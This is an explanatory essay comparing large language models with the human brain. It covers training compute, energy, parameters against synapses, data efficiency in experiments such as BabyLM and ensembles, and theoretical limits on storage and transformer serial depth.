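A trend of fivefold growth a year through GPT-3 crosses 10²² FLOP in the spring of 2018, 10²⁴ in early 2021 and 10²⁶ at the end of 2023. If the brain does 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, training runs growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would still reach a lifetime's total in 2030, and runs growing 2.4× a year would reach it in 2034. Errors in the compute figures for models affect the date even less. Another list from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the figure in its database, but a gap that size moves the date by only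 about nine months.

The lifetime total leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person was born, so the biological-anchors forecast treats it as only one of several possible benchmarks. Carlsmith also stressed that a computer powerful enough to run a system may be far too weak to train it. One image classifier, for example, took a billion times as much compute to train as it uses to classify a single image.

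If the central estimate of the brain's computation is right, models in use need much less computation than a brain. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about as much computation as a brain does in ten lifetimes, but running it takes only about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, that is 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain.

### Energy

Energy is easier to compare, because the brain's power use is much better known than its computation. At 20 watts, a brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours in 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 56,000 times as much. Its calculation starts from 246 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, then adjusts for other equipment, cooling and chips usually drawing about three quarters of their maximum power. The number of chip-hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so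 the true total could be quite different.

On the central estimate, training Grok 4 used 56,000 times as much energy as the brain for 500 times the computation, which makes the brain about 110 times as efficient. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, it is about as efficient as xAI's chips, and if it does 10¹⁷, it is about 11,000 times as efficient. Any precise claim about the brain's efficiency therefore depends on the estimate of its computation. The energy used to train Grok 4 also serves every copy that xAI runs, whereas each person has to learn from birth.

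### Parameters and synapses

Parameters are the closest thing in a model to synapses, since both determine how strongly one unit affects another. A brain has 33 to 330 times as many synapses as a 3-trillion-parameter model has parameters. Parameter counts grow much more slowly than training compute, so a given uncertainty in the brain estimate translates into more years of growth. At the 28% a year measured from Megatron-Turing NLG to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, parameter counts would take 14 years to grow from 3 trillion to the low estimate for synapses and 24 years to reach the high one.

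But a synapse and a parameter may not store the same amount of information. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each parameter. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, enough to distinguish 26 different strengths, and other estimates go as low as a quarter of a bit. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives 4.7 distinguishable states, which seems to confuse states with bits.) At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's raw storage is only 10 to 100 times that of the model. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, or one bit for every thousand synapses.

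Much of the brain also does things that a language model doesn't have to do. About 70 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and about 16 billion are in the cortex. The classic language areas take up perhaps 6% of the cortex, or about a billion neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, that is 1 to 10 trillion synapses, about as many as the largest models have parameters. This match is less meaningful than it looks, because people use many other parts of the brain to understand what words refer to. Carlsmith's impression is also that neuroscientists have become less willing to give each region of the cortex one specialised job.

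The brain's activity is sparse, like that of a mixture of experts. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram says that a few percent of neurons are firing at any moment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. The brain's percentage depends on the length of time considered. At Carlsmith's firing rates, 0.01 to 0.1% of neurons fire in a given millisecond, and roughly 1 to 10% in a tenth of a second. An idle synapse keeps its strength, just as an idle expert keeps its parameters. Synapses should therefore be compared with total parameters, and spikes per second with a model's arithmetic per second.

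Counting parameters also ignores what the brain may store in its wiring. A few lines of code can describe which units of a model are connected, and training changes only the strengths of those connections. In the brain, synapses form and disappear throughout life, so the pattern of connections can also store information. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 36 bits, almost eight times the 4.7 bits for the strength of the connection. Most of those 36 bits probably aren't learned, because neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, and genes and chance determine much of the pattern.

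| Basis of comparison | Brain | Model with 3 trillion parameters | Brain as a multiple of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹² | 33 to 330 |
| Raw storage in bits, ignoring wiring | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 10 to 100 |
| Connections in language areas only | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹² | 0.3 to 3 |
| Learned information in the brain, on the lowest estimate, against the model's raw storage (bits) | 10¹¹ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 0.002 |

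The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a model doesn't fill all of its storage with useful information either. But the first three rows alone differ a thousandfold, so the number of synapses is a poor guide to when models will be as large as brains.

### Why growth may matter more than size

Some people think the important difference between machines and human brains is how easily each can grow. The human brain roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Its size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and because the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Evolution is also slow and, as Carlsmith points out, can't redesign the brain from scratch. OpenAI's largest model grew about tenfold in under three years, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the reports about GPT-4 are right.

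Whether one large learner is better than many small ones depends partly on how the resources a learner needs grow with its size. If a brain's needs grow with the square of the number of things it discovers for itself, a brain that discovers ten things needs 100 units of resources. Ten brains that discover one thing each need only 10 units in total, and they can teach one another the rest with fairly little extra. If needs were simply proportional, one learner could discover all ten things with 10 units and wouldn't need teaching. On this argument, people had to rely on culture because large brains required so many resources, while machines can simply be made larger.

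This is only partly true of AI models. The compute needed to run a dense model is proportional to its size, but a developer who doubles the parameters under the Chinchilla recipe also doubles the text, so training takes about four times as much compute. Training compute then rises with the square of model size, much as the brain's demands do in the example. The developer's real advantages are that it can complete the training within months and has to do it only once for all the copies.

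### Hinton's case for digital learners

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital learners may be better than biological ones because they can share what they learn. A model's parameters are numbers, so many computers can run identical copies of it. Each copy can train on different text, calculate how its parameters should change, and send those changes to the others. If every copy then applies the average change, each one learns from the text used to train all of them.

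Brains can't copy synapse strengths to one another the way models can copy parameters, because no two brains are wired the same way and the strength of a synapse in one would be useless in another. People mostly share knowledge through language, at a few dozen bits per second. At 40 bits per second, reading out the parameters of a 3-trillion-parameter model would take about 38,000 years.

Hinton also notes that language models store far more facts than any person, though they have perhaps a hundredth as many connections. He suggests that backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. This part of his case is weaker, because models are trained on over a thousand times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime. They could therefore store more facts even if they learned less from each page.

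The argument about sharing is stronger, because developers already share learning across chips in every large training run. Thousands of chips process different pieces of text and combine the resulting changes to the model. It is less clear that copies could pool what they learn at work. As Wolfram points out, brains mix learning with thinking, while current language models learn first. If ten copies kept learning in ten different jobs for a month, their parameters would diverge, and averaging them might destroy some of what each copy had learned. DeepSeek's method for merging its specialist models into V4 does pool their skills, but it requires further training.

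### Would a larger network be a different kind of mind?

Machines could grow and share knowledge much faster than people without becoming a new kind of mind. Wolfram considers arguments on both sides. Humans can combine words into endless new sentences, while cats, which have far fewer neurons, can't. Artificial networks also seem to have gained new abilities as they passed a series of size thresholds. A larger brain might therefore handle millions of concepts, compared with the roughly 30,000 common words in a human language.

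Wolfram believes that above a fairly low threshold, almost all systems are capable of equally sophisticated computation. If so, a larger brain wouldn't do a fundamentally more powerful kind of computation, though it might find more shortcuts for predicting the world. Comparisons among people and between species also count against a simple link between brain size and intelligence. Healthy human brains vary in size by as much as a factor of two, but people with the largest brains don't learn in a fundamentally different way. Elephants have much larger brains than people but aren't more intelligent.

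Any comparison with the brain also has limits. Carlsmith compares his project to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a model might match people at a task with much less computation than a brain uses. Having as much computation as a brain also does not guarantee success, because the developer still has to find the right software.

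But hardware is probably no longer the main obstacle. If Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly right, the largest training runs passed a human lifetime's computation in about 2021. Where people still learn better than models, differences in data, learning methods and architecture are more likely to explain why.

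## Experiments on learning from human-sized amounts of data

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is 250,000 times as many. In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that language models received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. The gap has grown since then because developers use more text every year.

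The amount of language a person learns from is uncertain, but only by a small factor. Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and estimates about 200 million tokens by adulthood (*The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Podcast). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research finding that children process grammar like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

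The ratio of 250,000 exaggerates how much better people learn than models, because people and models learn different things. V4-Pro's training text covers far more subjects than any child has read about. A better test is to train a model on only as much text as a child encounters and measure how much it learns.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, the organisers of the BabyLM challenge have invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a standard collection of text, including 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. Participants may also choose their own text.

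The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score a little under 90%, and a group's majority answer is right 96% of the time.

The best result Bazin and colleagues found was from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. An ordinary model that only predicted the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT's training text was less childlike than the challenge's name suggests. Two thirds of it came from educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model, so GPT-BERT may have benefited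 indirectly from far more text than it was trained on.

The 2025 round had 32 entries. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers limited the number of passes over the text for the first time, to about ten. They thought dozens of passes were unlike anything a child experiences, and more passes had favoured teams with more computers. They also began to score how closely models resembled people, for example in which words they predicted poorly and how they formed the past tense of invented verbs.

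| Words allowed | Model | Main idea | Language tasks | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | GPT-BERT (baseline) | Predicts next words and hidden words | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| 100 million | Simple Diffusion (winner, language) | Fills in hidden words in stages | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 million | CLASS-IT (winner, similarity) | Extra training on instructions | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 10 million | GPT-BERT (baseline) | Predicts next words and hidden words | 57.3 | 13.4 |
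| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner, language) | Hides the words the model finds hardest | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 million | MoEP (winner, similarity) | Mixture of experts | 53.2 | 31.5 |

In the 100-million-word track, the previous year's method beat both winners on both measures. Progress was clearer in the 10-million-word track, though the language score rose by only one point. More training compute did not reliably produce a better model in either track. BabyLM's fourth round, in 2026, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

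### What the small models couldn't learn

Models did much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "the boy who is tall can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. A learner who always moved the first such verb would produce "is the boy who tall can swim?" Children rarely hear sentences that would contradict that rule, yet they learn the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky took this as evidence that people are born with constraints on the grammars they consider.

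Models trained on conversations with children tend not to follow the right rule for forming questions. In tests of this, models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance, and more text didn't help. Outside grammar, the small models' scores on basic world knowledge stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at judging whether a reply suited a conversation.

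The organisers also hoped to test models by prompting them with a task, without examples or extra training, but the models had been trained on too little text for this to work reliably. The ability to learn from a prompt typically appears abruptly, after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which contain 20 to 40 times as many words as the larger track allows. A model's quickest way of learning therefore seems to depend on earlier training on many more words than a child hears.

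Researchers disagree about what the challenge has established. Its organisers, Wilcox et al. (2025), concluded from the first round that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not by humanlike means. Bazin and colleagues reply that the results don't refute Chomsky's view that grammar is inborn, because no model trained on so little text consistently matches people. They add that the results don't confirm it either, since a better model might still succeed without inborn grammar.

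Bazin and colleagues also argue that children and models must work differently, because models learn as much grammar from Wikipedia as from an equal amount of conversation with children. This is weaker evidence than the models' failures, because conversation with children may contain no more information about grammar than other text, and in some societies adults rarely speak to young children directly.

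### Spending compute to save text

Developers also have a practical reason to make models learn more from less text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the supply of web text grows 3% a year while spending on pretraining compute grows fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text were almost as good as training on new text each time, but that the gains fell off quickly after that.

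Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but a fixed 200 million tokens of text, about 150 million words. With ordinary methods, too many passes over the training text or too many parameters led the model to memorise it and predict new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They fixed this by increasing weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size, along the curve

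L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model of this kind would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 if each model was allowed to memorise a little more. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, so a group covers more.

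The researchers estimate that with infinitely many infinitely large models, this approach would match an ordinary model trained on 5.17 times as much text. Nobody can build that ensemble, but they also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Later work has achieved larger savings in data. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, also used 100 million tokens and found that earlier training recipes could make a model worse as the compute budget grew, because settings such as weight decay have to change with the model's size. Their own recipe lowered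 the loss by over 0.15, and the gains continued at compute budgets up to 12 times those used to develop it.

| Experiment | Text used | Method | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Various | Up to four passes | Nearly fourfold |
| Kim and colleagues, web text | 200 million tokens | Weight decay, repetition, ensembles | 5.17-fold (estimated limit) |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | 4 billion tokens | Repetition and ensembles on a pretrained model | 17.5-fold |
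| Q Labs | 100 million tokens | Ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models | Tenfold |

These savings require a great deal of compute. The largest single model that Kim and colleagues trained was 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and it went over the text eight times, so it used about 1,100 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 1,100-fold in under four and a half years, so developers could eventually use this approach at larger scales. Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will last with more text, but their main web-text experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth as much data as V4-Pro's training did.

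Developers can also generate extra training material. An essay on the forum LessWrong describes an experiment with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. Researchers first trained a model to predict how such grids would change, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This worked better than first training on ten times as much web text. Part of what a model learns from ordinary text is apparently a general skill in finding rules, which it can also learn without text.

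None of these methods comes close to cutting the training data needed by a factor of 250,000. If the tenfold reduction held at full scale, V4-Pro would still need 2.5 trillion words, or 25,000 childhoods' worth.

### Evolution as earlier training

People may need less data because evolution has already done some of the learning, but the size of the genome limits how much. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 3 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 6 terabytes, 8,000 times as much as the whole genome. Patel concludes that evolution can't have supplied anything like a set of trained parameters. He thinks it more likely found good learning rules and goals.

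A small amount of information can still replace a lot of experience. A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites a study in which researchers gave a program basic notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it then learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people. Byrnes objects that the program wasn't a deep learning system, so its success is weak evidence of how efficiently neural networks learn. The objection is fair, but the study suggests that part of the human advantage could come from a short list of built-in assumptions.

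Inborn curiosity could be on that list. Agent57, a game-playing program that earned rewards for reaching new situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where earlier programs had hardly scored because they rarely found a reward.

Patel's best objection is that models still need a lot of training to learn new skills after pretraining. If pretraining on trillions of words only gives a model what evolution gave humans, the model should then learn new skills about as easily as an educated adult. But developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Developers may want models to be reliable as well as competent, which would explain some of the extra training but probably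 not all of it.

### Richer senses and the choice of what to learn

Children learn from what they see, hear and touch as well as from words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second over 16,000 waking hours, which gives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and compared this with 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each.

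The LessWrong essay corrects this estimate. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, and the two eyes see mostly the same things. Training datasets have also grown to as many as 40 trillion tokens. By this revised count, children don't learn from less data than models. A 12-year-old's eyes have supplied 4 times as much data as a model's training text takes up in storage, or perhaps 15 times as much information if predictable text is discounted.

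But Byrnes, Patel and the writer Gwern all point out that people who are blind from birth grow up about as intelligent as everyone else. This is a serious problem for any explanation based on the amount of sensory data, since vision provides nearly all of it. Deafblind people receive even less, but they still have touch and movement, so a modest amount of physical experience might matter a great deal even though the total number of bits can't be what counts.

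Experiments with images haven't shown much benefit either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers released a collection of pictures and text, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline. The only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9, against 31.1 for the baseline. This may partly reflect how the organisers supplied the images. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* will start a separate competition on this question in 2026.

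Children also choose what to attend to and can ask questions. In theory, a learner who always picks the most informative example needs far fewer examples. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that this explains much of children's ability to learn from little data, because they will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore at random. BabyLM researchers have tried training models on simple sentences first, but this hasn't consistently improved results. Letting a model select which words it trains on has worked better, as in the winning AMLM entry. In 2025, feedback from a larger teacher model was still less effective than ordinary training on human text.

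### Replaying memories

The brain replays experiences, particularly in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. AI systems can do something similar by learning a model of their environment and practising inside it. Dreamer 4, a system that plays the video game Minecraft, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely in its own simulation. It collected diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, and did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

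EfficientZero V2 combines practice of this kind with planning and the reuse of old experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1. It beat the human baseline in 15 of the games but failed badly in others, such as Private Eye, where it scored about 100 and people score about 70,000. It did worst in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore sensibly, which suggests that replay can't make up for missing background knowledge.

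Byrnes thinks replay is mostly irrelevant to the comparison with people. Someone thinking over yesterday's conversation pays less attention to today's, so replay replaces new experience and adds little to the total. To turn 100 million words into V4-Pro's 25 trillion, a person would have to replay each word 250,000 times. That would require the brain to do a huge amount of very fast rehearsal outside awareness, which one commenter finds plausible but Byrnes doesn't.

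### Very large networks on very little data

Larger models learn more from each example, and the brain has far more synapses than any known model has parameters. Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much this could help. Compared with a compute-optimal model, an infinitely large one has no loss from too few parameters, so it can reach the same total with less text:

text saved = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

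Here α and β are the formula's exponents for parameters and data. Patel finds a saving of about tenfold, and the corrected constants give about sevenfold. By this formula, no increase in model size could make up for a gap of thousands of times or more.

The Chinchilla formula describes ordinary training, and other training methods can give different results. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues found an exponent of 1.02 for model size, compared with about 0.34 in the formula. But their curve also levels off, and they estimate that the limit, with ensembles, is about a fivefold reduction in the text needed. The formula and these experiments therefore both suggest that, with known methods, increasing model size alone reduces the text needed by a factor of 5 to 10.

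Gwern proposes a method that might break this pattern. It builds on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly finds a general rule. He suggests training a dense network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully chosen words, with strong regularisation (pressure against memorising, such as weight decay). The size of the training steps would rise and fall in cycles to push the network away from memorised solutions. If he is right, the network would forget most details, as people do, but apply what it learned more reliably.

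Nobody has tested this at scale. One pass over the text would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, so Grok 4's training compute would be enough for about 6,000 passes. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the parameters alone would fill about 2,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Gwern suggests a smaller test on difficult arithmetic, to see whether the method makes small models improve faster as they grow. Until someone runs it, grokking on toy problems is weak evidence that a huge language model would do the same.

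Byrnes concedes that the story of the brain as an enormous, data-efficient network is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. He notes that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

### Is the comparison unfair?

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap disappears once the comparison includes what people learned earlier. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about 17 years learning how objects move and what other people do. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of that as well as how to drive.

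The essay's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that took away some of this advantage from people. They redesigned a simple video game so that familiar clues no longer helped, for example by turning keys and monsters into plain blocks. When they hid most of the visual clues about objects, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. A learning program, tested on a smaller version, was largely unaffected when the researchers hid what objects were and how they could be used. People's speed in a new game therefore depends heavily on what they already know. The players still had some general knowledge in the hardest version, so even this test didn't compare two learners starting from nothing.

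A model that already knows a lot can also learn quickly. Leading models can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its documentation once. The essay also cites progress on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, as a sign that models are approaching human efficiency at learning new patterns. One commenter replies that prior knowledge helps even on these puzzles, because they are easier for anyone who has learned to see.

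Byrnes accepts that a driving system's whole training shouldn't be compared with just a person's 30 hours of practice. But he objects that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

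The essay answers that model size is part of the problem. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion coarsely rounded parameters, so a system that learns as well as a human might not fit in the car. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. This guess can't settle the argument, and Byrnes is right that no one has demonstrated such learning.

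### Do models learn in a different way?

Several prominent researchers think the gap reflects a basic weakness. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that models generalise much worse than people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that a model trained to imitate text doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions. LeCun thinks machines need to learn how the world works from sensory data and use that knowledge to plan. Different results would count against each of these claims. Others think that further training, larger models and learning from the prompt will close the gap.

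| View | What would count against it | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalise much worse than people (Sutskever) | A model that learns new skills in many fields from as few examples as an educated adult | Partial: quick learning from prompts, but heavy use of expert examples in training |
| Imitating text isn't learning from experience (Sutton) | A general system that keeps improving from its own actions after release | Partial: reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts, but mostly before release |
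| Models need sensory experience and a model of the world (LeCun) | A text-only model that handles new physical situations as well as people | Little direct evidence, though the abilities of blind people weaken the case for vision |
| Scale, context and further training are enough | Larger models that need as many examples for each new skill, or gains from size that run out when text is scarce | Partial: gains from size level off in small experiments with fixed text |

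Sutskever's claim fits the results with small amounts of text better than the results with large pretrained models. A model trained on only as much text as a child encounters is worse than a child at almost everything except basic grammar, but a model trained on trillions of words can learn some new things from a single example. The strongest evidence for his claim is now the number of examples developers still use to teach pretrained models specialised skills.

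People who agree about the gap still draw opposite conclusions from it. Byrnes thinks much better algorithms remain to be found and that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system as capable as a person. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks such systems are far off because nobody knows how to close the gap. The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions. Most known methods for narrowing the gap, such as ensembles, replay and larger networks, save data by using more compute, so the essay's author expects better learners to need more compute.

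The experiments with scarce text support Patel's view of existing methods, but they can't rule out an undiscovered method that saves both data and compute. The cellular automata experiment is a modest example of a method that saves both. Patel adds that inefficient learning may not prevent AI systems from doing much of people's work, because developers can spread its cost over billions of uses.

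## Calculated bounds on what a model can store, compute and serve

Researchers can calculate some limits on models from their design or from chip speed, without training anything at full scale. Four of these limits matter for large language models: how much the parameters can store, how many sequential steps a model can take before it produces a token, how large it can be and still answer quickly, and how much compute a training run of fixed length can use. Each calculation depends on assumptions, so a developer who can change an assumption can change the limit.

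### Storage in bits per parameter

A parameter that takes up 16 bits of memory could in principle hold 16 bits of information, but parameters in trained models hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much using generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A model can't work out random details, so it has to store them, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information there was to store. A birth date with 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200), and a whole biography takes about 48.

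Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Exposures differ from passes over the training text, because a single pass over a large web crawl may show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on data with no structure, made up of random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits (log₂ 2,048), so a sequence carries 704. A model that has memorised a sequence can predict its tokens, so someone with access to the model needs fewer bits to write the sequence down. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored.

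As the researchers added sequences, the saving rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. The average was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

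Estimates of how many bits a model stores per parameter depend on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own small transformers. Li, who estimates model size by testing recall of obscure facts, takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Capacity with a trillion parameters |
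|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.5 | 440 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, with parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 gigabytes |

The last column is a long extrapolation, because a trillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of the largest model in the random-sequence experiments. Most models of that size are also mixtures of experts, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that this matters little for storage. A model with 32 experts held only 1.3 times less than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

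Storage is no longer a serious limit on large models' knowledge of well-known facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold 2 trillion bits, enough for about 42 billion of the invented biographies, or several for every person alive. That is 20 times the lowest estimate of what a human brain learns. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters.

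A model's capacity limits how much of its training text it can keep. A model as good as Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.974, needs about 2.85 further bits to identify each token, even after using everything it has learned about language. If the same holds for 30 trillion tokens of modern training text, storing all of it would take 8.5 × 10¹³ bits, about 24 times the capacity of a trillion-parameter model at 3.5 bits per parameter. The model therefore has to keep general patterns and discard most of the detail. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to predict new text better.

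Rare facts are the most likely to be lost. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Poor training text makes the loss worse. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much like naming the website it came from, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Developers can therefore fit more useful knowledge into a model of fixed size by choosing and labelling its training text, but only up to the measured capacity.

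### Serial depth in a single pass

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a thousand swaps of the cups. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, but a transformer processes them all at once and has only as many sequential steps as it has layers, perhaps a hundred, to work out where the ball is before it produces its next token.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit of this kind for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can solve. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Fixed depth means that a longer input can make the circuit wider but can't lengthen the chain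 of gates between input and answer.

The theorem holds because a layer consists of sums, products and comparisons, each of which a shallow circuit can do for all tokens at once. Stacking a fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. These problems include any that split into many independent pieces, such as checking whether most of a million votes are "yes".

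Other problems almost certainly lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a grammar can generate a given sentence, when both are part of the input, or checking whether a long list of if-then rules contradicts itself. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers can't solve these problems in one pass. Their conclusion depends on a conjecture, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved, that some problems an ordinary computer solves efficiently can't be split up this far. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers that use far more precise numbers than would be practical.

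Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the weakness comes from the property that made transformers easy to scale. A transformer handles all the tokens of a text simultaneously, so a developer can train it on thousands of chips. They speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

#### How written steps lift the limit

The theorem covers one pass through the layers. When a model writes out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought, it adds each new token to its input and runs again. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do 100,000 layers of work in sequence. In the example with the cups, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to follow at most one swap.

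The gain depends on how many steps the model may take. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, about ten for 1,000 tokens, adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself is enough for tasks like following the cups. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) agree with the theory. Three of the four arithmetic problems tested were inherently serial, and transformers could represent the right answers to those three only by writing out steps.

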